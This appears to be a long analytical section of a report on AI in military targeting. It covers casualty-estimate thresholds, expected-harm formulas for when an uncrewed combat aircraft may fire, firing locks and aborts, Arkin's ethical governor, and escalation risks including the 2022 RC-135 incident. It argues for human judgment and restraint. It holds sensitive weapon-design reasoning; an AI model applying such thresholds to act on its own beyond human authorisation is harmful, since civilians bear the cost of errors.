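At the first three levels, a "low" estimate means that an unprotected person standing outside the boundary would have less than a 10% chance of a serious wound. The Joint Chiefs assume this person is wearing a summer-weight uniform, an assumption that poorly fits a child in a yard. The estimate also excludes weapon malfunctions, secondary explosions such as those from a weapons cache, and unpredictable passers-by. According to the same instruction, most incidents of collateral damage come from misidentifying the target. At Minab, even a flawless estimate would have left out the pupils if it had treated the target as a naval building.

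AI could improve parts of this work. In *Warriors and War Algorithms*, a paper for the Naval War College, US Air Force officer Thorne (2020) argues that better models would help analysts foresee indirect effects they now miss. AI could help most where the population tables are weakest. For example, software might detect that laundry has started to appear outside a supposedly empty building.

### What a casualty threshold does

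Some forces set a non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which an officer needs approval from someone more senior. The legal scholar Dorsey (2025) explains in *Proportionality under Pressure* that a strike below the value may go ahead without that approval or further checks that it is lawful.

The value determines who decides whether to strike, and it may not account for the military advantage of a particular strike. Suppose the value is ten, and a strike on one parked supply lorry would probably kill three people in the next house. The strike is within the value, but killing three people to destroy a lorry may well be excessive. A strike that would probably kill 12 people exceeds the value, yet a general might lawfully approve it if the target were a missile battery about to fire on a city. The duty to take precautions also applies to strikes within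 the value. If waiting an hour would let the three people leave the house, and the lorry will still be there, the crew should wait.

The American method treats how many civilian casualties an attack will cause and whether that harm is excessive as separate questions. They are the fourth and fifth of five questions that the Joint Chiefs want staff to answer before any attack. CICDE (2014), the French forces' joint doctrine centre, similarly presents its estimation method as support for a decision and not as a restrictive framework.

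The Pentagon dropped the cut-off value from its doctrine in 2018, according to the trade publication Defense Daily. Sarah Holewinski, a former human rights adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, regretted losing a rule that forced commanders to discuss acceptable harm before a campaign. Dorsey cites a grimmer account from an Israeli operator, who told +972 Magazine that anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two could be bombed without special permission, even if 20 civilians would die, and that in practice "the principle of proportionality did not exist". Both accounts are plausible because the effect of a cut-off depends on the number chosen. If it is zero, an officer has to ask before knowingly killing any civilian, but if it is 20, junior officers may learn that 20 deaths need no explanation.

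### Which parts to give to software

Zając defends a larger role for machines by dividing the proportionality test into three parts: estimating the harm, assessing the military advantage and judging whether the harm is excessive. Different people can do each part, as they often do in a headquarters. Zając calls the harm estimate "physics, not ethics" and would give it to software. People would keep the other two parts but could complete them before the weapon is launched.

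The simplest way to use an autonomous weapon under this scheme is to send it only where there are no civilians, or to forbid any attack that risks more than negligible harm. For a specific target, a commander could instead set a maximum level of harm, and the weapon would attack only if its estimate of the harm stayed below that limit. The limit has to expire because a target's importance can change. A rail link will probably matter as much tomorrow as today, but a building at the centre of an enemy's defences may lose its importance within an hour.

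Zając's most controversial proposal is to set a "price tag" for a whole class of targets. Every few days, commanders would decide how many civilian deaths they could accept to destroy any tank in a given sector. The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso objects that this trivialises the judgment, and other critics doubt that anyone can state in advance how many lives a radar or a factory is worth. Zając replies that commanders can set rough limits, though not exact figures. Most people would agree that killing 100 civilians to destroy a tank is usually excessive and that killing one usually is not. Zając adds that the software would not account for a particular tank's special importance, so it would hold fire more often than a person would.

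That last claim is true only if commanders base the number of civilian deaths they permit on the least valuable tank the weapon might encounter. If they base it on an average tank, the software will permit too many deaths for every tank worth less. Zając concedes that the software may also fail to recognise abandoned tanks, which are worth very little. If the limit is two deaths, the weapon may also carry out a strike that kills two passers-by when waiting would have let them get clear, unless a separate requirement makes it look for a safer moment.

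Zając compares the price tag to the formulas governments used to distribute COVID vaccines. The comparison shows that following a formula need not be inhumane. But people waiting for a vaccine could usually hold the officials who wrote the formula to account, while civilians living near the tank have no say in its price tag.

Zając expects few of these problems for an aircraft that attacks only other aircraft, because civilians are rarely close to an aerial target. That is mostly right over open sea, but over a town the wreckage and any missile that misses could fall on civilians, so the estimate should cover the ground below.

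In *Artificial Intelligence and The Just War Proportionality Principle*, Chapa (2022) considers what happens when the forecast is wrong. To adapt Chapa's example, suppose a commander expects a night attack to kill ten civilians and a day attack to kill 100, and reasonably believes that the objective justifies ten deaths but not 100. The commander attacks at night, but the forecast had reversed the two figures, and 100 people die. Although the evidence supported attacking at night, it was the wrong choice on the facts.

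Chapa, who works for the US Department of the Air Force, argues that an institution can narrow this gap long before the attack, and has a duty to do so. Bombing involved uncertainty before AI. In the Second World War, half of American bombs typically fell more than about 1,200 feet from their targets. Laser guidance cut that distance to 25 feet during the war in Southeast Asia, but half the bombs still fell farther away. Deep learning adds errors that are harder to foresee, so Chapa wants models that are easier to explain, and commanders who understand the models well enough to recognise when they are likely to fail.

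The duty seems right, but a general education in AI may be a weaker remedy than a record of the model's past errors. The record would show a commander, for example, that the model undercounts people in apartment blocks at night, which knowing how a neural network learns would not. In the United States, the Joint Targeting School gives its analysts an hour's introduction to automated tools after their exams and does not test them on it. Passing the course is therefore little evidence that an analyst can tell when the software is wrong.

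Chapa's argument also exposes a weak point in Zając's. Physics determines what a blast does to a wall, but not how many people are behind it or which harms to count. A programme can give the estimate to software only if the software also shows how far off the estimate may be.

However, better forecasts may not lead to fewer deaths. Chapa assumes that commanders want to comply with the rule, so better information leads them to less harmful choices. But under a fixed threshold, correcting an estimate that runs too high allows strikes that the old estimate would have stopped. An advocate of recalibration quoted by Defense Daily presents this as a benefit because it would "improve freedom of action". It may well be a benefit in a particular case, but total harm could still rise.

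Dorsey is more concerned with how numbers affect the person who reads them. A commander who first sees an estimate of five deaths may adjust only a little from five, even when later information justifies a much larger change. Psychologists call this anchoring. Dorsey adds that commanders who repeatedly follow the software may lose the skill to judge for themselves, and that a fixed casualty figure can make a difficult moral judgment look like a calculation.

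Taylor Woodcock, a legal scholar whose work Dorsey draws on, distinguishes software that supplies information from software that recommends an answer. In Woodcock's view, a system that labels an attack "proportionate" is unfit for purpose, because it would match the case to patterns in earlier data instead of judging it on its own circumstances, and it could not understand what a human life is worth. Software that only supplies information is less objectionable, but its selection of facts can still steer the decision.

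These are serious concerns, though neither writer tests commanders with and without an estimate. The participants in *Black Box Warfare* were, if anything, warier of software than of human sources. Removing the estimate would not guarantee better judgment either. Zając cites evidence that commanders tend to overrate the advantage of attacks they favour and to value their own troops above foreign civilians. A pilot who wants a strike to go ahead may also lower the estimate without quite meaning to, but if it is written down, a lawyer can at least dispute it.

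Some of the technical objections are now dated, since current language models can read a commander's plan and many reports, then discuss the particular case in plain English. This makes Woodcock's distinction more important, because a fluent paragraph on why five deaths are acceptable might sway a tired commander more than the figure alone, and the software that wrote it cannot be held responsible for the deaths.

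All four writers leave the judgment of excessiveness to people, but they differ over how far in advance people may make it. A limit on civilian harm for one identified target, with an expiry time, resembles the orders pilots already carry out. A standing limit for a class of targets is harder to defend, because nobody considers the people who live near each one. A programme could therefore let commanders accept some civilian harm only for targets they have named, and set the limit at zero for any target the aircraft finds on its own.

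### Two strikes with the same average

Suppose planners can attack a radar in two ways. Strike A has a 90% chance of killing no civilians and a 10% chance of killing 20, because a bus sometimes stops beside the site. Strike B is certain to kill two people who live there.

average for A = (0.9 × 0) + (0.1 × 20) = 2

average for B = 1 × 2 = 2

A limit of three on the average number of deaths allows both strikes. A screen that showed only the most likely outcome would be worse, because it would show zero for A. A limit of ten on the 95th percentile would allow B but rule out A. The 95th percentile is the smallest number of deaths that a strike has at least a 95% chance of not exceeding, which is 20 for A and two for B.

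The comparison depends heavily on the percentile chosen. At the 90th percentile, A's figure is zero, so A looks safer than B. A limit on the 95th percentile can also miss a rarer disaster. Strike C has a 4% chance of killing 50 people and otherwise kills nobody. Its average is also two deaths, but its 95th percentile is zero. Averaging the worst 5% of outcomes captures this risk. In the worst five cases out of 100, C kills 50 people four times and nobody once, an average of 40 deaths.

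| Strike | Possible outcomes | Average deaths | 95th percentile | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% none, 10% 20 deaths | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| B | Certain to kill two | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 96% none, 4% 50 deaths | 2 | 0 | 40 |

These figures do not show which strike is right. B is within every limit here, but it is certain to kill two people, and many planners would choose A for that reason. The treaty covers harm that an attack "may be expected to cause" without stating how likely the harm must be. Staff can use the range to look for ways to reduce the harm. If A's danger comes from a bus, someone can watch the road and call off the attack if it appears, which may remove most of the risk. B will kill two people unless planners change the weapon, the timing or the target.

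Suppose an air force carries out 100 strikes of either kind. The expected toll is 200 deaths, and every strike is allowed because its average toll of two is within the limit of three. With B, the toll is exactly 200. With A, if the strikes are independent, the toll would usually fall between 80 and 320, and the chance that all 100 kill nobody is about one in 38,000. If every estimate relies on the same faulty population table, the errors will not cancel out, and the toll could be far higher.

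A limit on each strike does not show this total. Under the law, attacks are mainly judged one at a time, although Zając quotes a Red Cross commentary that a coordinated attack in many places "can only be judged in its entirety". A programme can go further and show commanders the running total. It could require a senior review each time the expected deaths from approved strikes rise by another 25. With strikes like these, a review would follow roughly every 13th approval.

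### What a programme can require

The software should give a range with probabilities instead of a single figure. For strike A, the screen might show "probably none; one chance in ten of about 20 deaths, if a bus is present". Testers can then check that users have understood by asking them what might go wrong and how likely it is. If the software lacks the data to give a range, it should show "unknown" rather than zero.

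The same screen should show the assumptions behind the range, including the date of the images, the number of people assumed to be present, the weapon and its fuze, and any harm the estimate leaves out. In 2015 the Joint Chiefs already required analysts to warn the commander if they had no images less than 90 days old. Reviewers should also be able to change an assumption and see how the estimate changes. If the estimate for the house rises from five casualties to 15 when displaced relatives are assumed to be inside, finding out who is there will help more than refining the blast model.

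The system should keep every version of the estimate. Staff who try eight combinations of weapon, aimpoint and time may find a safer way to attack, as the duty of precaution requires, or they may only find the combination for which the model's error is most favourable. A reviewer who sees only the last version cannot tell which of these happened.

The commander should record the military advantage in writing, preferably before seeing the casualty estimate, so that the estimate cannot anchor the judgment and it is harder to inflate the advantage to fit the harm. The entry should be specific. From "Opens a route for tonight's rescue flight, until 04:00", a reviewer can see what is at stake and when the judgment expires, whereas "Degrades enemy air defences" would fit almost any radar. After seeing the estimate, the commander should add why the expected harm is not excessive and what would change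 the decision. The software should not draft this explanation or offer a verdict on proportionality.

Testers can check whether the written judgment reflects a real weighing of military advantage against expected casualties. They could give commanders pairs of practice cases with the same casualty estimate but very different advantages. If the commanders approve both at nearly the same rate, they are probably relying on the estimate and giving little weight to the advantage. To test for anchoring, testers could give one group an initial estimate of two deaths and another group an estimate of 15, then correct both to eight. Any large difference between the groups' later approvals would support Dorsey's concern.

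Investigators also need to compare the estimates with what happened. Pentagon officials have argued that compiling statistics on how well the estimating tools perform is impractical. The researcher Larry Lewis told Defense Daily that it is both practical and necessary, because predicted and actual harm differ. If the software gives each of 100 strikes a 10% chance of killing civilians, and those estimates are accurate, about ten strikes will kill civilians. If 20 do, the estimates are almost certainly too low, because accurate estimates would lead to 20 or more such strikes only about once in 500 times.

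Strikes that nobody has investigated must not count as harmless. Suppose the software predicted that civilians would die at 10% of 100 strike sites, and investigators reach 40 of the sites and find that civilians died at eight. The rate among the investigated sites is 20%. A database that records no civilian deaths at the other 60 would show a rate of 8%, and the software would seem slightly too cautious when it may have understated the risk by half.

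If the estimates are too low, commanders should widen the ranges without waiting for engineers to correct the model. If the estimates are too high, correcting them will let more strikes pass the existing threshold, so a senior officer should decide whether to lower the threshold too.

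## Specifying when the system must hold fire

A government may not want a strike even when the target is a verified military one and expected civilian harm is well within the commander's limit. In a limited war, for example, an enemy transport aircraft deep inside its own country's territory is usually a lawful target, but leaders who hope for a ceasefire within days may prefer not to attack it.

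The legal rules mostly state what a force may not attack. A requirement of restraint goes further and forbids the system to attack anything unless someone has given it a reason and an order. The designer therefore makes "do not fire" the default and lists the conditions that must all hold before the system may fire. An aircraft that never fired would pass every test of those conditions, so testers also need cases in which it should fire.

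### Five limits on firing

Each limit involves a choice, and a programme can get it wrong in either direction.

| Limit | Choice to make | Cost of being too strict | Cost of being too loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons locked by default | Which conditions must all hold before they unlock | A faulty check blocks a shot that would have saved a crew | One software fault or false track is enough for a launch |
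| Area and time | How much sky, and for how long | An attacker can wait just outside the line | The aircraft meets traffic that planners never considered |
| Expiring clearance | How long it lasts and what ends it early | The pilot keeps having to renew it | The aircraft fires at a contact that has turned for home |
| Lost link | Whether to lock, finish the current attack or carry on | A jammer can disarm the whole patrol | Nobody can withdraw an order that has become wrong |
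| Abort | Who may stop an attack, and until when | Hasty or faked aborts waste good shots | The person who sees the mistake cannot stop the weapon |

A default lock keeps the launch circuit disabled until every condition holds, and disables it again after a restart, a power failure or a handover between pilots. Testers should trigger all three events at awkward moments. If each condition wrongly blocks 1% of good shots, and the conditions fail independently, three conditions let through about 97% of good shots and ten let through about 90%. An extra condition is worth the additional blocked shots if it catches errors the others miss.

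In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) is generally critical of autonomous weapons but accepts that a tightly drawn "kill box" could greatly reduce attacks on the wrong targets. Such a box would help most in settings such as air combat, where military and civilian objects are easier to tell apart than in a city. It would be less help to a machine in recognising an enemy who has surrendered or is too badly damaged to fight.

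The boundary has to allow for the missile's flight time. A missile averaging 2,000 knots takes 36 seconds to cover 20 nautical miles, and in that time a target flying at 500 knots covers five. If the aircraft checks only where the target is at launch, the missile may hit it up to five miles outside the permitted area. The requirement should therefore apply to the predicted point of impact, with a margin in case the target turns.

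The example of a patrol near a border used a clearance of 30 seconds. A fighter turning at six degrees a second can reverse course in that time, so the clearance could still be in force after an attacker has turned for home. The clearance should therefore lapse early if the contact turns away. The 30 seconds should also start when the pilot gives the order. If jamming delays the message by 20 seconds and the aircraft counts from receipt, it could fire as late as 50 seconds after the pilot's decision.

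Designers must first define when a link counts as "lost". Suppose the pilot's aircraft sends a signal every second, and the uncrewed aircraft locks its weapons after missing three in a row. If 1% of signals fail at random, it will lock them about once every 280 hours. If 10% fail, it will lock them about three times an hour. Real failures tend to come in clusters, for example when a banking aircraft's wing blocks its antenna, so engineers need flight data to choose how many missed signals should trigger the lock.

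Sparrow points out that a weapon that has to "phone home" loses speed and the ability to work where communications are poor, two of the main military advantages of autonomy. Near a border in a crisis, that loss is small, and an aircraft that is out of contact should lock its weapons and fly to its holding area. In open war, a commander might let it continue an attack on one named target until the existing clearance runs out, but it should not start another.

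In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a chapter on command and AI, Filler argues that control lies in the decision to activate a weapon and the conditions set for its use, and calls stopping it in mid-flight a "fantasy". That is about right at short range. From five nautical miles, the missile in the earlier example arrives in nine seconds, which gives a pilot hardly any time to notice an airliner and react. From 20 miles there may be time, and the duty to suspend an unlawful attack still applies. A programme should therefore provide an abort wherever the weapon allows one, show the pilot how long the abort will remain available, and never loosen another limit because an abort exists.

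### How sure the system must be

The software can still misidentify a contact that meets all these conditions, so the programme has to decide how much doubt is acceptable.

Let *p* be the probability that the contact is hostile. Let *W* be the harm of a wrongful attack, such as shooting down an airliner, and *H* the harm of wrongly holding fire, such as letting an attacker reach a tanker. Assume for now that the right choice does no harm. Then:

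expected harm of firing = (1 − *p*) × *W*

expected harm of holding fire = *p* × *H*

Firing does less expected harm when (1 − *p*)*W* is smaller than *pH*. Rearranging gives the threshold:

*p* > *W* ÷ (*W* + *H*)

If *W* is 90 and *H* is 10, *p* must exceed 90 ÷ 100, or 0.90. If no crew is at risk and *H* falls to 1, *p* must exceed 90 ÷ 91, or about 0.989.

Suppose *p* is 0.95. The expected harm of firing is 0.05 × 90 = 4.5, whether or not a crew is at risk. The expected harm of holding fire is 9.5 if a crew is at risk and 0.95 if not. The same evidence therefore supports firing only when a crew is at risk.

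Only the ratio of *W* to *H* matters. Officials have to say how many times worse one mistake is than the other, without having to put a value on a life. A named person should sign for that ratio before the mission.

The higher threshold is harder to meet and to test. In the earlier example of a patrol that met 10,000 contacts, 98% of those flagged by two independent sensors were hostile, which is enough when a crew is at risk but not when only an uncrewed aircraft is. To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of the contacts scored just above the threshold are hostile, testers need a sample of 29 in which every contact is hostile. For 98.9%, they need 272. In both cases *p* is the true frequency of hostile contacts in the airspace where the aircraft will fly, not the software's raw score.

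A large *H* can lower the threshold too far. If *H* is also 90, because the contact may be about to shoot down a full transport aircraft, the threshold falls to 0.5, and the formula would allow a shot at odds only slightly better than even. The duty to verify the target still applies, so the programme should set a minimum for *p* that no value of *H* can lower.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula considers only two choices, firing now or not firing at all. In the case with a crew at risk and *p* at 0.95, it favours firing. But suppose that waiting 20 seconds would let a camera identify the contact, and that the delay would cause a harm of 1 if the contact is hostile. The expected harm of waiting is 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, much less than the 4.5 from firing at once. The requirement should therefore make the system look for a safer option, such as waiting, warning the contact or moving away,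 before it applies the threshold.

The formula also assumes that a correct shot does no harm. Shooting down an aircraft that really is hostile can still widen a war. If *E* is the harm of that escalation, the expected harm of firing becomes (1 − *p*)*W* + *pE*, and the threshold becomes:

*p* > *W* ÷ (*W* + *H* − *E*)

With *W* at 90, *H* at 10 and *E* at 5, *p* must exceed 90 ÷ 95, or about 0.947. If *E* rises to 10, the threshold reaches 1, so the shot is not justified even if the target is certain. Spending more on better identification will not help in these cases.

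*E* is also the hardest of the quantities to estimate. The just war scholar Renic, writing about decisions to resort to force, thinks it is largely a mistake to hope that AI can help leaders follow the principle that they should weigh the probability of escalation. AI is good at calculating probabilities, but Renic argues that no software can remove the limits to foresight. Advisers can allow for those limits by estimating *E* as a range. If they put it anywhere between 2 and 12, the threshold runs from about 0.918 to a level that no evidence could meet, and the aircraft should hold fire.

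Some people would object to weighing an innocent person's death against the loss of an aircraft at all. Sparrow argues that a soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse it by pointing out that others kill three. The formula does not resolve this objection, which is a good reason to use it only as an extra ground for holding fire, after an attack has passed the legal tests.

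### Self-defence without a crew

The case for a strict threshold is clearest when an uncrewed aircraft is defending only itself. Existing rules were written mainly with crews in mind. Lin (2016), in *Drones and the Standing Rules of Engagement Regarding Self-Defense*, quotes American rules that give unit commanders an "inherent right and obligation" to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. Under those rules, a military aircraft illuminated by an air-defence battery's fire-control radar may be allowed to destroy the radar. Lin asks, but does not answer, whether the operator of an armed drone could do the same.

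Australian doctrine gives commanders more discretion. According to an article from the Royal Australian Navy, the doctrine treats self-defence as an inherent right of nations but not of military units, and orders can modify how units may defend themselves. A commander under such a doctrine could withdraw uncrewed aircraft's permission to defend themselves.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin's point that a machine has no need to protect itself is a good argument for specifying when the system must hold fire. In a chapter published by UNODA (2017), the United Nations disarmament office, Arkin adds that armed forces can sacrifice such a machine if necessary. Deptula (2024), in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, quotes a summary from a 2019 United Nations meeting that similarly lists less need for immediate fire in self-defence among the ways autonomy could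 protect civilians.

In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel near an American drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and then struck it, and the drone was lost. CNAS's *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024) notes that this behaviour would have broken a US-Russian agreement on incidents at sea if the drone had carried a crew. Suppose the drone had been an armed CCA with authority to defend itself. The hostile act was plain, so *p* would have been close to 1, and the basic formula would have favoured firing. But with *H* at 1, any *E* of 1 or more would have meant holding fire. Losing the drone cost money but left leaders time to choose a response, whereas shooting down a Russian pilot could have taken much of that choice away.

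An air force can undermine limits on when an uncrewed aircraft may fire by flying it aggressively. Sparrow expects armed forces to use uncrewed aircraft more aggressively in peacetime because no pilot is at risk. According to the Lieber Institute's *Clarity and Consequence* (2025), designers intend aircraft like Anduril's Fury, the CCA now called the FQ-44, to draw fire and give human pilots extra seconds to decide. That may well protect pilots and civilians. But if such an aircraft could also fire in self-defence, an air force could gain permission to fire by sending it to provoke an attack.

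A sensible default would be for an uncrewed aircraft under attack to turn away and release decoys, even at the risk of being lost. If a crewed aircraft nearby is in danger, the pilot could still clear a shot using the higher value of *H*. The American rules that Lin quotes already extend self-defence to other US forces nearby. Testers could simulate the same radar threat with and without a tanker present and check that the CCA behaves differently.

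In open war, this default would let an enemy who knows that CCAs will not shoot back destroy them safely. Losing ten, at nearly $30 million each, would cost nearly $300 million and expose the tankers they were protecting. A commander could then raise *H* by written order, for a stated period, instead of letting the aircraft decide its own value.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin has also proposed software that would block unethical force. He calls it an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It would sit between the software that proposes an attack and the weapons that carry it out.

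The governor first turns sensor data into simple statements, such as "the target is in the permitted area" or "the target is near a hospital". It compares these with prohibitions drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and a single match blocks the attack. If nothing forbids the attack, it checks whether an order requires it, and holds fire if none does. Finally, it searches the available weapons and release points for the combination expected to do the least harm, and blocks the attack if that harm is still too great relative to the importance of the target.

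Arkin's team tested a prototype in a simulator. In one scenario, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as cultural property. In another, a convoy stood near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point that spared both buildings, although the bomb might have killed the people in the taxi. It accepted that risk because a table in the software allowed a low level of civilian harm for a target of that importance. Under the limit of zero suggested earlier for targets that an aircraft finds by itself, the governor would have held fire.

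In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, Sharkey (2012) objects that the governor does no sensing itself and relies on recognition systems that others had yet to build. Machine vision has improved greatly since, but the governor still depends on such systems. At Minab, a governor's rule protecting schools would never have applied if the governor had relied on the outdated target record.

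Sharkey also separates an easy proportionality problem, choosing the weapon that harms the fewest people, from the hard one of deciding whether to strike at all. The governor's search deals with the easy problem, but whoever fills in its table, or Wright's grid, still has to solve the hard one. Sharkey dislikes the word "ethical" for the same reason. If the law makes the owner of a care home install a thermostat to keep residents warm, the thermostat only carries out a moral decision made by the people who required it.

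Sparrow objects more fundamentally that ethics is not a list of clear rules with a clear order of priority, and that applying it depends on understanding what an action means. Having the machine refer difficult cases to a person would not be enough, because if it cannot be trusted to judge a case, it cannot be trusted to notice that the case is difficult. This objection is persuasive against software meant to reason about ethics, but it has less force against an aircraft that has a short list of permitted situations and refers everything else to its pilot. Such an aircraft must still recognise correctly whether a situation is on the list, but it does not need to recognise a moral dilemma.

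These objections leave room for a more modest device, a block that can stop a shot but never authorise one. Arkin's rule that the absence of a prohibition is not enough to permit an attack is worth keeping, provided a person gives the order. In 2017 Arkin thought ethical software was probably a decade or two from battlefield use, and he told the writer Hyman that he did not know whether the Pentagon would use his design. A simple block could come sooner. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026) reports that in February the US Air Force validated its shared software standard on several CCA types. That could make it easier to put the same block on every airframe, with a separate monitor to enforce it.

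### Whether AI weakens restraint

Even a good block on firing may change how people behave. Toni Erskine, a scholar of international relations, argues that only people and organised bodies such as states can have a duty of restraint, because only they can reflect on their reasons and answer for what they do. Machines cannot yet do this, but people tend to treat them as if they could. An operator who feels that the machine shares the decision may feel less need to question it, leaving the duty with something that cannot carry it out.

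Erskine gives the example of the Super aEgis II, a South Korean armed sentry that can find, track and shoot at targets by itself. The current version requires an operator to enter a password and authorise the shot. An operator who always accepts the machine's choice still has the authority to hold fire but no longer exercises restraint.

Erskine sees a similar danger when governments use AI to decide whether to go to war, because a single confident forecast can make an uncertain case for force look settled. Filler agrees and adds that the uncertainty of war has historically encouraged restraint. These are arguments about how people are likely to behave, and the experiments on automation bias only partly support them.

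Operators may judge shots less carefully when they know a firing block is in place. Suppose that without the block they wrongly approve two of every 100 bad shots. With a block that catches 90% of bad shots, they relax and approve 30, of which three get through. Wrongful attacks rise by half even though the block works as specified. Testers should therefore measure how the operators and the software perform together. When the block finds nothing wrong, the display should not show a green tick or the word "approved", because the block has established only that no programmed limit applied.

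Filler also warns that a commander who rejects a more precise and tightly constrained AI system, and knowingly uses a slower or less discriminating human process, accepts deaths that might have been avoided. In such cases, Filler writes, "restraint itself becomes ethically costly". Filler means restraint in using AI, but holding fire can also lead to avoidable deaths, since a missile launcher that escapes today may hit an apartment block tonight. The argument depends on evidence that the AI is more precise in the conditions at hand, and Filler accepts that a simpler, more predictable system can be the better choice.

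A programme can take both concerns seriously by counting both kinds of mistake. Suppose that in the same set of trials, version A makes one wrongful attack and wrongly holds fire five times, while version B makes no wrongful attacks but wrongly holds fire 12 times. With *W* at 90 and *H* at 10, A's total is 140 and B's is 120, so B is better. If *H* rises to 20 because more people depend on the aircraft's protection, A's total is 190 and B's is 240, so the more cautious version does more harm.

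## Judging how AI could escalate a confrontation in the air

The rule for holding fire requires an estimate of *E*, the harm done when a correct shot widens a war. To estimate even a rough range for *E*, planners have to know how an encounter between aircraft can escalate and how software changes that. Direct evidence is scarce. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, which is mainly about nuclear forces, Horowitz (2026) finds logical arguments on both sides and no empirical evidence to decide between them. For confrontations in the air, there are a few wargames, some well-documented incidents that did not involve AI, and experiments with language models in simulated crises.

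### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Escalation is deliberate when leaders take a step knowing it will intensify or widen a conflict. It is inadvertent when someone intends the act but not its effect on the other side. It is accidental when nobody with authority intends the act.

A government escalates deliberately if it authorises its CCAs to shoot at anything that crosses a set boundary, and accidentally if a software fault releases a missile. Inadvertent escalation is the easiest to overlook because it can happen when every system works as intended. Suppose an air force sends uncrewed aircraft to watch the roads of a nuclear-armed neighbour, and AI combines their pictures into a live map of truck-mounted missile launchers. The air force may only want early warning. But the neighbour depends on those launchers to retaliate after a nuclear attack, so its leaders may fear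 a disarming strike and feel pressure to act first. Horowitz describes this danger but also gives a reason to doubt it: the launchers would move again while the attacker was passing on their positions and sending weapons. That would ease the pressure to act first only if the neighbour's leaders found it reassuring during a crisis.

Locking the weapons guards against accidental weapons fire, but the other side could still misread a surveillance flight. A planner has to consider beforehand how they will interpret it.

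One crisis can contain more than one kind of escalation. If a fault launches a missile, the launch is an accident for the side that fired it, but a retaliatory airstrike is deliberate. The airstrike is also unwarranted if the leaders who order it wrongly believe that the launch was intentional. Investigators and test designers should therefore classify each step separately.

### What software could change

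A wrong label can lead people to escalate deliberately for a false reason, much as it led the Patriot crews to fire on allied aircraft. Armed encounters in a crisis are rare, so developers of machine learning models have to simulate most of their training examples, and a model may be wrong wherever the simulation is. Horowitz makes this point about software for detecting nuclear attacks, for which there is no large set of real examples. In 1983 a Soviet warning system, which did not use machine learning, reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly reported a malfunction instead of an attack. An officer who trusted the system more might have passed the warning on. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, adds that an adversary could deceive such software, for example with deepfakes.

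Software may also reduce some mistakes. Chierici, in *Intent at Hypersonic Velocity*, notes that data from a hypersonic missile and an airliner differ so much that an advanced system may be less likely to confuse the two. A patrol and the start of an attack are much harder to tell apart.

Speed is another concern. Two fighters flying towards each other at 500 knots each close a gap of 50 nautical miles in three minutes. If a pilot needs five minutes to get a decision from headquarters, the aircraft will meet before the answer comes. Software that reacts within a second leaves even less time to consult if it acts on its own, and it gives the other side a reason to stop consulting too. In a wargame that the American research organisation RAND ran for its 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, the speed of such systems led to inadvertent escalation. RAND calls the report exploratory.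 A single game can show that players escalate inadvertently, but not how often real commanders would.

Speed can also help. Horowitz points out that hurried people rely on quick intuition, and that software that detects a threat sooner could give them more time to think. If it spots the approaching fighter two minutes earlier, there is just enough time for the five-minute call to headquarters. But an air force could also use those two minutes to shoot first, so a requirement should state what the time is for. For instance, it could require the system to open the line to headquarters at first detection and keep the weapons locked until headquarters answers, except in self-defence.

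Automated systems on two sides may also react to each other and escalate before people can intervene. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* discusses this fear as "flash wars". The term recalls the American stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped erase about a trillion dollars in share value within minutes. No authority can stop two air forces the way an exchange can halt trading.

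A simple model shows how such a loop might work. Suppose aircraft A answers each move by aircraft B, such as a turn towards it, with a move *a* times as strong, and B answers A's moves with ones *b* times as strong. Each full exchange multiplies the strength of the moves by *a* × *b*. If both figures are 1.2, the factor is 1.44, and five exchanges make the moves about six times as strong (1.44⁵ ≈ 6.2), which takes ten seconds at two seconds an exchange. If *a* falls to 0.8 and *b* stays at 1.2, the factor is 0.96 and the confrontation slowly dies down.

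Real manoeuvres have no single scale of strength, but the model still shows why testing is limited. An air force can measure *a* in its own software, but *b* depends on the opponent's software and may change with its next update. Testers can try their aircraft against many simulated opponents, including badly designed ones. Designers can also limit the aircraft to two automatic responses, after which it moves away and waits for a person to decide what to do next.

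### An order that nobody gave

On 29 September 2022, a Russian fighter pilot over the Black Sea may have come close to starting a war because of an ambiguous phrase. Two armed Su-27s met a British RC-135 Rivet Joint, an unarmed surveillance aircraft, in international airspace. The encounter lasted about 90 minutes, according to The Aviationist's *Russian Pilot Deliberately Shot At RAF RC-135 Last Year* (2023), and one of the fighters released a missile from beyond visual range. Russia blamed a technical malfunction, and Britain publicly accepted the explanation.

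A year later, three senior Western defence sources contradicted it in the BBC's *Rogue Russian pilot tried to shoot down RAF aircraft in 2022* (2023). They said that the British aircraft, which carries a crew of up to 30, had intercepted the Russians' radio traffic, and that one pilot believed he had permission to fire and launched two missiles, the first of which missed. The War Zone's *Russian Su-27's Missile Missed RC-135 Spy Plane After Deliberate Launch* reports that the words from the ground were something like "you have the target", and that the second Russian pilot protested after the first launch. King's College London's *Russian harassment of NATO aircraft and escalation risk* notes that American officials had earlier told the New York Times that the missile did not launch properly. Both accounts come from unnamed officials, who agree that the pilot misunderstood the message from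 the ground but differ on what happened to the missile.

The incident involved no AI, so it is evidence about orders, not software. A CCA might avoid this mistake because its controls can keep "follow this track" and "fire at this track" as separate commands. But if its software misread an order, there might be no second pilot to object. The aircraft should therefore repeat the order back, naming the action and the track, and wait for confirmation before it unlocks a weapon.

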